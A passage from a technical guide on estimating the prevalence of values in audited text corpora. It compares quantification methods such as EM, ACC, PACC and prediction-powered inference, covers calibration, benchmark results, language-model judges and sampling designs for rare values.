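The first average is the PCC estimate, because the current share still equals the old one and rescaling changes nothing. Later rounds remove the pull towards the annotated share. Near the limit, each round here removes only about a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate depends on the stopping rule. An auditor who stopped once a round changed the share by less than 0.1 percentage points would report 1.5%. Five rounds, the most that Saerens and colleagues needed in their first experiment, would give 2.3% here.

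With only two possible scores, EM converges to the ACC estimate, because the mixture has to reproduce only the flagged share, and ACC solves for the share that reproduces it exactly. If the ACC estimate is below 0%, EM converges to 0% instead, and if it is above 100%, EM converges to 100%.

An auditor must run the algorithm separately on each corpus. Pooling chosen and rejected responses, for example, would produce one share for both and rescale every response's probability towards it.

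### Why there is one answer

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that EM can't stop at a local maximum, a share that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Saerens and colleagues had warned that it might. The expression inside each logarithm is linear in the shares, the logarithm of a linear function is concave (it never curves upwards), and a sum of concave functions is concave, so any local maximum is also the highest point. The auditor can therefore use any standard method for maximising concave functions instead of EM. The first guess affects only the speed, except that a share that starts at zero stays there, because every rescaled probability is also zero.

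A concave function can still have a flat top, where many shares fit equally well. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that, with unlimited data, the maximum is unique and correct if label shift holds, the classifier is calibrated, and no class's distribution of scores is a mix of the others'. For a calibrated classifier, the last condition is equivalent to the matrix of average probabilities within each true class being invertible. With a yes/no label, this means the average score must differ between texts with the value and texts without it.

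Tasche calls this kind of guarantee Fisher consistency, meaning that the method returns exactly the right share when given the whole population instead of a sample. Both ACC and EM have this property under label shift, but we can't tell from it how large the error will be in a sample. In one of Tasche's simulations, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test items and a true share of 1%, EM estimated 0.7% and ACC estimated −0.1%.

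The property still helps rule out methods. CDE-Iterate resembles EM but labels each item yes or no in every round and counts the labels. In the running example, its first count is 5.75%. Rescaling to that share lowers a flagged text's probability to 0.494, just under one half, so the second count is zero. In Tasche's example, CDE-Iterate gives 0% when the true share is 5% and 1.2% when it is 10%, even with unlimited data.

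### What finer scores add

EM has an advantage over ACC only when the scores take more than two values. Garg and colleagues explain this by treating the confusion matrix as a crude form of calibration that gives every text with the same predicted label the same probability. When they ran maximum likelihood on these crude probabilities, the error was about the same as with the matrix method. With finer probabilities, the mean squared error was between two and ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift, so the gain came from the finer probabilities rather than from maximum likelihood.

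They tested this on artificial data and two sets of images. On the artificial data, they grouped the true probabilities into bins and found that more bins meant less error. But an auditor has to estimate the probability for each bin from annotated texts, so too many bins would make the calibration worse.

The four score bands from the previous section show how large the gain is for a rare value. With the same numbers of texts, maximum likelihood has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points when the true share is 1% and 1.8 points when it is 40%. These are close to the standard errors of the best single ACC threshold for each share, and EM doesn't require the auditor to choose a threshold.

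Saerens and colleagues also found EM more accurate than the confusion-matrix method. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of artificial examples from two classes. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the matrix method 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer for diabetes (24.8% against 31.3%) and breast cancer (18.0% against 26.2%), but not for liver disease (24.6% against 21.5%). However, they measured the confusion matrix on the training data, which put the matrix method at a disadvantage.

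EM gives a single estimate with no interval. To get one, an auditor can resample the annotated and audited texts many times, recalibrate and rerun EM each time, and report the spread of the estimates. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) offer a Bayesian alternative based on the same mixture in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*. Their method sorts the scores into bins and estimates the share together with each class's distribution across the bins, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both. They recommend bins with equal numbers of annotated items, which they found more robust to biased scores than bins of equal width.

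### Dependence on calibration

EM treats each score as a true probability in the annotated corpus. Suppose the classifier in the running example is overconfident and gives flagged texts a score of 0.90 instead of 0.64, and unflagged texts 0.01 instead of 0.023. EM then estimates a share of 5.1% instead of 1% in the audited corpus, and 12.7% instead of 10% even in the annotated corpus. ACC still gives the right answers, because the flags haven't changed.

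Garg and colleagues derive an upper bound on EM's error with two parts. The first shrinks as the audited sample grows. The second depends on the calibration error, which classifying more texts doesn't reduce. Annotating more texts does reduce it, but only down to the limit of what the chosen calibration function can fit.

The choice of function can matter a lot. Alexandari and colleagues tested several on image classifiers, including bias-corrected temperature scaling, which adds a separate constant for each class to ordinary temperature scaling. For a yes/no label, it is the same as Platt scaling. The table gives the median squared error in the ratio of new to old share on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, under the most extreme shifts they tested. The last column gives results for the multi-class version of PACC.

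| Calibration | EM | PACC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

EM was much worse than PACC without the constants and much better with them. Temperature scaling can leave the average score for a class too high or too low, and EM is sensitive to that error. The advantage was smaller under mild shifts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a regularised version of the matrix method sometimes did slightly better than EM. The researchers created all these shifts by resampling images according to their labels, so the label shift assumption held by design.

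### The old share after class weighting

The old share also appears in the denominator of the rescaling formula, where a wrong value causes a lasting error. Alexandari and colleagues prove that when the audited corpus is just like the annotated one, EM returns the old shares only if they equal the classifier's average predicted probabilities. They therefore recommend estimating the old shares by averaging the calibrated scores on held-out annotated data instead of counting labels.

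A test on photographs of diabetic eye disease compared counting labels with averaging the classifier's scores as ways to estimate the old shares. When the scores came from temperature scaling, rescaling the probabilities with the counted shares lowered classification accuracy by about 65 percentage points in one setting and 92 in another. Using the average scores instead raised accuracy by about 2 points in both. With bias-corrected temperature scaling, the two methods gave the same accuracy.

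Class weighting creates a similar mismatch. Weighting the two classes equally, as in the earlier example, gives scores that are right for a corpus in which half the texts have the value. If the flags in the running example came from such a classifier, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.17 instead of 0.64 and 0.023. EM's estimate for the audited corpus, where the true share is 1%, then depends on the old share the auditor enters:

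| Scores | Old share entered | EM estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 10%, the share of annotated texts with the value | 100% |
| Weighted | 27%, the average score on annotated texts | 11% |
| Weighted | 50%, the share implied by the weights | 1% |
| Recalibrated on unweighted annotated texts | 10% | 1% |

If the average is assumed to be 10%, even an unflagged text looks like evidence for the value, because its score of 0.17 is above that average. Replacing 10% with the average score is not enough, because the scores are not calibrated for the annotated corpus.

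To find the shares implied by class weights, the auditor multiplies each class's share of the training texts by its weight and divides by the total. After oversampling or undersampling, the implied shares are those in the resampled training set. Classifiers may not respond to weights exactly as this calculation assumes, so it is safer to recalibrate on held-out texts in their natural proportions. Scores from prompted language models need the same recalibration.

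### Many values at once

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested EM on Reuters news stories from 37 topics. In each of 143,500 runs, they drew 1,000 stories for training and 1,000 for testing, with random shares of each topic in both sets. They used four kinds of classifier, all with Platt scaling and three also without it.

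With two classes (one topic against the rest), EM reduced the average error of the calibrated classifiers' counts by over 40%, but increased the error for uncalibrated classifiers by about 70%. The table shows the calibrated classifiers' errors as the number of topics grew. An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Classes | Error of the plain count | Error after EM | Average rounds |
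|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 113 |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.049 | 267 |
| 37 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 415 |

With 37 topics, EM more than tripled the error, and in 9% of runs it had not converged after 1,000 iterations. It tended to give many topics a share of zero and assign most of the stories to a few others.

Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shares have changed substantially. They base the last condition on their results for the quality of the probabilities. They found no clear relationship between the size of the change and the error in the shares.

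The small amount of data per class may be part of the explanation, along with the number of classes. With 37 topics, a training set of 1,000 stories has only about 27 per topic, which is very little for training or calibration. On CIFAR-100, Alexandari and colleagues had at least 7,000 held-out images for calibration, about 70 per class. In their tests under extreme shifts, EM with bias-corrected scaling had about a quarter of PACC's squared error. They did not compare EM with a plain count, however, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

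Audits that ask a separate yes/no question about each value can rely on the two-class results. A scheme that gives each text one of seven values, like that of Obi and colleagues, falls in the range where EM increased the error, so an auditor would need to test EM on held-out texts before using it.

### When label shift does not hold

EM can be badly wrong if the texts within each class differ from those in the training data. Tasche built test data in which the evidence for each class was weaker than in training, so that an item 16 times as likely in one class as in the other became four times as likely. When the true share was 1%, EM estimated 13.1% and ACC 15.8%, even with unlimited data.

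The error can also go the other way. In the earlier case where specificity was 0.97 in the audited corpus instead of 0.95, the classifier flagged 3.77% of the texts and ACC gave an impossible −1.6%. EM gives 4.6%, 2.6%, 1.7%, 1.2% and 0.8% in its first five rounds and continues down to zero. Depending on when they stopped EM, an auditor might report a plausible figure or conclude that the value was absent.

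In this example, EM's estimate goes to zero whenever the flagged share is no higher than the old false-positive rate of 5%. For finer scores, Tasche gives a general condition based on the odds for each audited text. The auditor divides the odds implied by the text's score by the odds implied by the old share. If these ratios average 1 or less, the estimate goes to zero. The average is 1.12 when the classifier flags 5.75% of the texts and 0.81 when it flags 3.77%. An average well below 1 suggests that the scores no longer fit the corpus, but one slightly below 1 could be due to chance.

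Saerens and colleagues proposed a test of whether the shares have changed, but it assumes label shift and can't check that assumption. The test doubles the difference between the log-likelihoods at the new and old shares and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. For the 100,000 texts in the running example, the statistic is about 5,100, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84. It would be just as large if p(y|x) had stayed the same and the true share were 5.8%, the estimate from EM's first round. In that case, every later round would increase the likelihood but move the estimate further from the true share.

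## How the correction methods compare in tests

Researchers test a correction method on corpora whose true shares they know, usually made from one large labelled dataset. They train a classifier on part of the dataset, draw hundreds or thousands of samples from the rest, each with a share chosen in advance, and compare the method's estimates with those shares. Forman introduced this procedure in 2005, and researchers now call it the artificial prevalence protocol.

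To make a sample of 500 reviews that is 10% positive, for example, researchers pick 50 positive and 450 negative reviews at random. Within each class, the reviews are just like those in the training set. Only the share of positive reviews differs, so the protocol creates label shift. This favours ACC, PACC and EM, which assume label shift, and the results can't show how well these methods work when the texts themselves change.

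González and colleagues note that critics of the protocol also consider many of the chosen shares unrealistic. Some researchers instead use dated texts, in which the shares change naturally over time, but such datasets are rare and the changes are sometimes small.

### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error is the difference between the estimated share and the true share. The relative error is that difference divided by the true share. An estimate of 5.75% for a true share of 1% and an estimate of 44.75% for a true share of 40% both have an absolute error of 4.75 percentage points, but their relative errors are 4.75 and 0.12. For rare values, the average absolute error can look small even when most estimates are several times too high.

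Relative error is undefined when the true share is zero, so Esuli and colleagues, who organised the LeQua 2022 competition, add half a text to each class's count before calculating the shares. If no text in a sample of 250 has the label and a method estimates 1%, or 2.5 texts, the relative error for that class is (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5. They then average the error over all classes, including the class of texts without the label.

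### Methods that match whole distributions

Several of the tested methods compare whole distributions of scores instead of a count or an average. HDy, named after the Hellinger distance, sorts the classifier's scores into bins and looks for the share at which a mixture of the two annotated classes best matches the scores in the new corpus. In the earlier example of score bands, 10% of texts with the value scored below 0.3, 20% in the middle band and 70% above 0.7, compared with 80%, 15% and 5% of texts without it. Suppose the audited texts divide into 74%, 14% and 12%. A share of 10% would give 73%, 15.5% and 11.5%, and no other share fits much better.

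DyS generalises HDy by allowing other distance measures, often the Topsøe distance. Kernel density methods replace the bins with smooth curves, so there are no bin edges to choose. With several classes, they also keep information about how the scores for different classes vary together. Hopkins and King's method, called readme, needs no classifier. It compares how often combinations of words occur in the two corpora, using many small random sets of words and averaging the results. All these methods assume that, within each class, the distributions they match are the same in both corpora.

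### Results under label shift

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 24 methods, 40 datasets and more than five million runs. The datasets were mostly tables of measurements or survey answers, not raw text. For yes/no labels, they combined six shares of "yes" labels in the training data, from 5% to 90%, with twelve in the test data, from 0% to 90%, and varied the amount of training data. In the main tests, every method that needed a classifier used the same kind of logistic regression.

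The table gives average errors in percentage points. With several classes, the figure is the percentage of items that would have to move to another class to make the estimated shares correct. (These are half the published figures, which add up the errors of all classes.)

| Method | Yes/no label | Three to five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 26.5 | 34.8 |
| PCC | 24.1 | 28.2 |
| ACC | 13.9 | 19.5 |
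| PACC | 5.4 | 14.5 |
| EM | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| Hopkins and King's readme | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Median Sweep | 5.3 | 22.3 |
| DyS | 5.7 | 22.9 |

The errors are large because the shares changed so much. Repeating the training share would have given an average error of about 35 points on the yes/no labels, and even classify and count did better than that.

For yes/no labels, ACC had more than twice the error of Median Sweep, although both correct the same classifier's counts with its error rates. Median Sweep did better because it ignores thresholds where Youden's J is small. However, it failed badly on one dataset, where the classifier's scores were too extreme for the rounded thresholds. PACC did best when the share of yes labels had changed little, and Median Sweep did best when it had changed a lot.

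With several classes, Median Sweep and DyS lost their advantage because they had to estimate each class separately against all the others. Estimating classes separately also raised PACC's error from 14.5 to 23.8 and ACC's from 19.5 to 31.0. An auditor who assigns each text exactly one value should therefore correct the shares of all the values together.

Schumacher and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the smaller datasets. With several classes, tuning helped most methods, and EM then did best, though this test covered only nine datasets. With yes/no labels, tuning hardly helped the correction methods and made some of the best ones slightly worse. Igiraneza and colleagues think the classifier matters more. In their simulations, all the methods became more accurate as the classifier got better at separating the classes.

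The 2022 LeQua competition used Amazon reviews of at least 200 characters that at least one reader had found useful. Entrants estimated the share of positive reviews in one task and the share of reviews in each of 28 product categories in the other. They could work with the raw text or with ready-made numerical vectors.

| Task | Training reviews | Test samples | Reviews per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
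| Positive or negative | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 28 product categories | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The competition's organisers drew the shares so that every possible combination was equally likely, and ranked entries by relative error. In the yes/no task, only about 1% of samples had a positive share below 1%. In the 28-category task, about 24% of category shares were that low, so it is a much better test for rare values. González and colleagues report that EM performed best in the competition.

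LeQua 2024 again included yes/no and multi-class tasks under label shift, and added one with ordered categories. Entrants received the data only as vectors, so they could concentrate on the correction rather than on representing the text. Igiraneza and colleagues ran twelve methods on three sets of yes/no data, one from 2022 and two from 2024. EM had the lowest average error on all three.

### Interval width and coverage

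An auditor also needs to know how far an estimate might be from the truth. A method for calculating 90% intervals has the right coverage if its intervals contain the true share in 90% of repeated tests. Among methods with enough coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most informative.

Igiraneza and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared their Bayesian method with eleven others. They used simulated scores, virus sequences labelled by resistance to an antibody, and product and film reviews. For each setting they drew 1,010 test samples, ten at each of 101 class shares from 0% to 100%. For methods that give only a single estimate, they computed intervals from 1,000 rounds of resampling.

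The Bayesian method had the narrowest intervals with enough coverage in most settings, and EM with resampling came second. In the simulations, the Bayesian method did best only when the classifier was fairly good and there were more than half as many annotated items as test items. With 250 annotated reviews and 1,000 test reviews, EM's intervals were at least as narrow as the Bayesian method's on two of the three review datasets. An audit might have 1,000 annotated texts and 100,000 audited ones, so the Bayesian method's advantage may not carry over.

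Igiraneza and colleagues also tested what happens when a classifier's scores are all too high. They added a constant to every score in log-odds, which left the ranking of the items unchanged. HDy and DyS, which used bins of equal width, became less accurate, and their intervals contained the true share less often. The kernel density method also got worse. PACC, Median Sweep, EM with recalibrated scores, and the Bayesian method with equal numbers of annotated items in each bin continued to perform well. These results are relevant to prompted language models, whose scores may also all be too high.

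Using eight bins instead of four made the Bayesian method's estimates more accurate, but using 16 or 32 brought little further gain and sometimes reduced coverage.

The simulated, antibody and review samples were all designed to have label shift. A method whose intervals had good coverage in these tests could still miss the true share in a corpus where the texts within each class have changed.

### When the texts change as well

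González and colleagues tested six methods under several kinds of shift, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained logistic regression on the words of 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They repeated each experiment with ten different training sets.

The first experiments tested label shift, varying the share of positive reviews from 2% to 98% in the training data and from 0% to 100% in the test data. When the two shares differed by 50 points, the average error was about 17 points for classify and count, 16 for PCC, 9 for ACC, 4 for PACC, and 3 for both EM and DyS. ACC occasionally made very large errors when only 2% or 98% of the training reviews were positive. In nearly half of the 100 worst cases, J was below 0.05.

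PCC had an average error of 11 points even when the share had not changed, although calibrated probabilities should give the right answer in that case. The cause is probably class weighting, because equal weights pull PCC's estimates towards 50% whatever the training share is. The researchers chose each method's settings, including whether to weight the classes equally, based on its error on samples with varied shares. Equal weighting would also explain why PCC's error was slightly lower, at 8 to 9 points, when the share had changed by 20 points.

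In the next test, the mix of products changed, with or without a change in the share of positive reviews. The table gives average errors in points for classifiers trained on data in which 50% of the reviews were positive. CC stands for classify and count.

| Change from training to test | CC | PCC | ACC | PACC | EM | DyS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
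| Share falls to 25%, same mix | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Books to electronics, share stays at 50% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Electronics to books, share stays at 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Books to electronics, share falls to 25% | 19.4 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
| Electronics to books, share falls to 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 8.0 |

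PCC was the most accurate method when only the products changed, as the theory of covariate shift predicts. But the true share was still 50% in that test, so an auditor who assumed no change would have made no error. EM was nearly perfect when only the share changed, but it was the worst or second worst method when only the products changed.

When both changed, the best method depended on whether the share of positive reviews rose or fell. Classify and count had an error of only 2.9 points in the last row of the table, because its false positives and misses happened to balance near a 25% share for these reviews. When the share rose to 75% instead, its error was 23.1 points. González and colleagues treat these cases as covariate shift, but they changed the share by picking reviews according to their labels. This adds label shift within each product category, which helps the methods that correct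 for it.

Errors were much smaller when the product mix changed less completely. When the mix changed by 90 points instead of 100 and the share stayed at 50%, EM's errors fell from 11.5 and 20.0 to 6.1 and 11.0. When the mix changed by half, every method's error was 3 points or less. In some of the 90-point tests, a tenth of the training reviews came from the other category. This suggests that auditors should annotate at least a few texts of every kind they expect in the audited corpus.

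In the next experiment, the researchers changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews, while all other reviews kept their proportions. This resembles the earlier case of privacy texts within respect for rights. ACC, PACC, EM and DyS all became less accurate than under ordinary label shift. PCC and classify and count improved, but only by luck. After the researchers removed positive book reviews, most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and these misses offset some of its overcount.

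The final experiment changed the definition of a positive review between training and testing. For example, a classifier might be trained to treat three or more stars as positive, then tested with only four or five stars counted as positive. Each rating made up a fifth of the reviews, so a classifier that applied the old definition perfectly would misestimate the positive share by 20 percentage points for every star the cut-off moved. All six methods got worse as the definitions differed more, although PCC sometimes appeared to improve because the changed definition offset its bias towards the positive share in the training data.

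No method was robust to every kind of shift. González and colleagues recommend PCC only when the shares are unlikely to change substantially, and otherwise prefer EM or PACC. An auditor can't tell from unlabelled texts which kind of shift has occurred, and so needs some labels from the new corpus to choose safely between the methods.

### How far the results apply to audits of values

The yes/no results apply most directly to audits that ask a separate question about each value. If each text has exactly one of several values, errors will probably be larger. EM did well with three to five classes in Schumacher and colleagues' tests but badly in the previous section's test, which had 37 news topics and few stories per topic. LeQua's 28-category task provided about 700 reviews per category on average, more than most audits could annotate for a rare value.

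The test samples were much smaller than an audited corpus. In the running example, at a true share of 10%, ACC's estimate would have a standard error of about 1.4 points with 500 test texts and about 0.1 points with 100,000, even if the auditor knew the error rates exactly. Much of the error in the unchanged samples above is probably sampling noise, which would almost disappear in a large audit, but the errors caused by a change of product would remain.

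An auditor would find the annotated samples harder to match. González and colleagues had 5,000 labelled reviews for each classifier. Igiraneza and colleagues sometimes used only 250 labelled texts to correct the estimates, but in the review tests half of these (125) were positive. If a value appears in 10% of texts, the auditor would have to annotate about 1,250 to find 125 that express it.

Reviews also differ from chatbot conversations in their text and labels. A review usually gives one person's opinion of one product, and the reviewer chooses the star rating. A conversation can be much longer and express a value in only one sentence, and outside annotators must decide whether that sentence counts. The tests on reviews therefore leave out disagreement between annotators. They also mainly use logistic regression, so their error figures don't show how accurate the same corrections would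 be with a prompted language model.

The biggest gap in these tests is rare values. González and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 10%. Schumacher and colleagues included 1% and 5%, but their overall averages combine these with shares as high as 90%. An average error of 1.5 percentage points is small for a true share of 40% but too large to be useful for a true share of 1%. Auditors can run the same protocol on their own annotated texts, using shares between 0% and 5% and reporting relative error. To also test how the methods handle a change in the texts, they can train the classifier on one source and test it on another.

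## Labels from the audited data, and how many are needed

An auditor who can have some of the audited texts labelled by hand no longer has to guess how the corpus differs from the annotated sample. The simplest method is to draw texts at random from the audited corpus, ask annotators to label them, and report the fraction that have the value. This uses no classifier, so there are no classifier errors to correct. The estimate is right on average, and its standard error is:

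√(share × (1 − share) / number of labelled texts)

The size of the corpus does not matter as long as the sample is a small part of it. For 1,000 labelled texts, the formula gives these results:

| True share | Expected texts with the value | Standard error (points) | 95% interval if the sample contains exactly that number | Labels needed for a standard error of one tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
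| 30% | 300 | 1.4 | 27.2% to 33.0% | 233 |
| 3% | 30 | 0.54 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 3,233 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.17 | 0.06% to 0.87% | 33,233 |

A few hundred labels are enough to estimate how often a common value appears. If a value appears in only 0.3% of texts, even 1,000 labels leave a range whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end, and about one in twenty samples of that size contains no text with the value.

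Random labels still compare well with the corrections in earlier sections. In the running example, where the true share is 1%, ACC had a standard error of 0.97 points with 1,000 annotated texts from the old corpus. Labelling 1,000 random texts from the audited corpus gives a standard error of 0.31 points and doesn't require assuming label shift. About 105 random labels would match ACC's standard error, although only about one of those texts would be expected to have the value.

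A random sample can also be used for every value in a taxonomy, because annotators can check each text for all of them. Measuring small differences takes far more labels. If a value appears in about 10% of both chosen and rejected responses, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 28,800 labelled responses of each kind. Labelling both responses to the same prompt reduces this number if the value tends to appear in both or neither.

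### Adding the classifier's predictions

An auditor can combine a small labelled sample with predictions for the whole corpus. The difference estimator, which Angelopoulos and colleagues used in 2023 as the basis of prediction-powered inference (PPI), is:

estimate = mean prediction over the corpus + mean of (human label − prediction) over the labelled sample

In the running example, the classifier flags 5.75% of the audited corpus. In a random sample from that corpus, annotators find the value in 1% of texts on average, so the mean gap between their labels and the classifier's is −4.75 points. Adding this gap to 5.75% gives an estimate of 1%. The classifier's errors don't bias the estimate, however large they are, because the sample measures the net error directly.

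However, a poor classifier can make the estimate noisier than the hand labels alone. The gap is −1 for every false positive and +1 for every miss, and at a share of 1% the classifier makes about five mistakes for every text that has the value. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = share in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of the corpus − flagged share of the sample)

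If the sample happens to contain too many flagged texts, it probably contains too many texts with the value, and the second term lowers the estimate. A λ of 1 gives the difference estimator and a λ of 0 gives the hand labels alone. The best λ in the running example is 0.14 at a share of 1% and 0.62 at 10%. These are the standard errors, in points, for 1,000 random labels and an unlimited number of unlabelled texts:

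| True share | Hand labels alone | Difference estimator | PPI++ with the best λ | ACC with the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.28 |

At 10%, the predictions are worth about 860 extra labels. At 1%, they are worth only about 110.

Chen and colleagues prove that the difference estimator has a lower large-sample variance than ACC when the labels are a random sample of the same data and the classifier is imperfect but better than chance. They also show that, for yes/no labels and flags, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve. In their simulations with 2,000 texts, PPI++'s intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the difference estimator's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, ACC's intervals were about ten times as wide as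 PPI++'s.

Another test of the methods used human votes between chatbot answers, with a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons labelled and two language models as judges. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for ACC. But the 41 to 49 hand labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the random-sample formula. With so few labels and such weak judges, the predictions seem not to have narrowed the intervals.

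### Old labels and new ones

The difference estimator loses its main advantage if the labels come from another corpus. In the annotated corpus of the running example, the true share is 10% and the classifier flags 12.5%, so the correction is −2.5 points. Applying it to the 5.75% flagged in the audited corpus gives 3.25%, more than three times the true share there. The classifier's error rates are the same in both corpora, but the correction needed depends on the true share.

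Lee and colleagues compared five estimators under this kind of label shift. Applied to the running example, they give:

| Estimator | With old labels | With random labels from the audited corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 5.75% | 5.75% |
| Share among the labelled texts | 10% | 1% |
| Difference estimator | 3.25% | 1% |
| Precision among flagged texts and share among unflagged ones, applied to the flags | 5.8% | 1% |
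| ACC | 1% | 1% |

In their simulation, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The true share was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. Only ACC remained unbiased throughout. Chen and colleagues' ranking does not contradict this, because they assume the labels come from the test data and leave label shift to future work.

PPI++ also has this problem. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from another source, PPI++ is unbiased under label shift only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into ACC. In the running example, λ would be 1.33 and the estimate would be 10% + 1.33 × (5.75% − 12.5%) = 1%.

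Reusing error rates is risky when comparing two sources. In one of Fiedler's tests, a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the second's. ACC with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With error rates measured separately for each model, the ACC interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put the first model ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true difference. The judge's J was only 0.09 on the first model's answers. An auditor comparing chosen and rejected responses should label a sample of each and report J for both.

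### Intervals for a corrected judge

For auditors who have only old labels, Lee and colleagues give an interval for ACC based on the variance formula already described, with an adjustment for small samples. They add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count of flagged texts. Without this adjustment, a judge that correctly flagged all 30 texts annotated as having the value would have an estimated sensitivity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. With it, the estimate is 31/32, or about 0.97. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

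At each of 21 true shares, the corrected 95% interval contained the true share in close to 95% of 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. The usual interval around the uncorrected count almost never contained it, except near the few shares where the count happens to be right. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between anonymous chatbots, the corrected intervals covered the true win rates of six models in 95% to 99% of random splits, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

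An auditor can narrow the interval by choosing how many labelled texts of each class to use. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten texts per class, estimating the error rates, and then aiming for:

texts without the value / texts with it ≈ (1/flagged share − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

In the running example this ratio is 16.4 × √(0.05/0.20), or about 8 to 1. With 1,000 labels, that split gives a standard error of 0.97 points, compared with 1.29 for an even split. The rule assumes an accurate judge. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 54 to 1, but lowers the standard error only to 0.93 points. Auditors can choose the split only if they already know which texts have the value, for example from an older labelled collection.

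Lee and colleagues also asked whether the same labels would be better used on the test data itself. They derived the conditions under which ACC, with unlimited unlabelled texts, has a lower variance than hand labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, ACC has a lower variance only when both exceed 0.854, and then only for some shares. At 0.90, these are shares between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95, between 6% and 94%. For a value with a share of 1%, both rates would have to be about 0.99.

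None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, came closest. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task. A random sample from the audited corpus removes the need to choose, since PPI++ can give weak predictions almost no weight.

The extra noise can also make rankings less accurate. When GPT-4.1 judged the six Chatbot Arena models and 10% of the data was labelled, its raw win rates ranked them correctly in 86% of splits, but the corrected rates did so in only 46%. With 40% labelled, the corrected rates were right in 75% of splits and the raw rates in 61%. For two weaker judges, whose raw rankings were right in 0% and 7% of splits, correction improved the rankings even with 10% labelled.

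In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) also found direct labelling more useful. Crayton measured how often chatbots made unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists after different follow-up prompts. A language model supplied the reference labels. Using 48 reference labels per prompt to correct the difference between two prompts gave a difference of 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Labelling 300 matched pairs of responses directly gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8).

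### Sampling rare values by score

When a value is rare, labeling a random sample is inefficient because most of the texts won't have the value. An auditor can instead label more of the texts that the classifier scores as likely to have it, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose the auditor of the 1% corpus labels 500 flagged texts and 500 unflagged ones. About 70 of the first group and one of the second will have the value. Taken together, that is 7% of the labelled texts, which says little about the corpus. The auditor has to weight each group by its size:

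0.0575 × 13.9% + 0.9425 × 0.21% = 1%

The standard error is 0.21 points, compared with 0.31 for a random sample of 1,000. The best split, about 310 flagged texts and 690 unflagged, gives 0.20, and a random sample would need almost 2,500 labels to match that. Most of the labels go to unflagged texts, even though few of those texts have the value, because they make up 94% of the corpus and any misses among them have a large effect on the estimate.

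Labelling 900 flagged texts and 100 unflagged ones would find about 125 texts with the value, but the standard error would rise to 0.44 points, higher than with random sampling. Four times out of five, none of the 100 unflagged texts would have the value, and the estimate would be around 0.8%. If one of them did, the estimate would be about 1.7%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest that estimates the share of each day's views that go to content violating a policy. The chance of sampling an item is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that even low-scoring items can enter the sample. The calculation then divides each sampled item's contribution by its sampling probability. An auditor who wants the share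 of texts rather than views would leave out the views.

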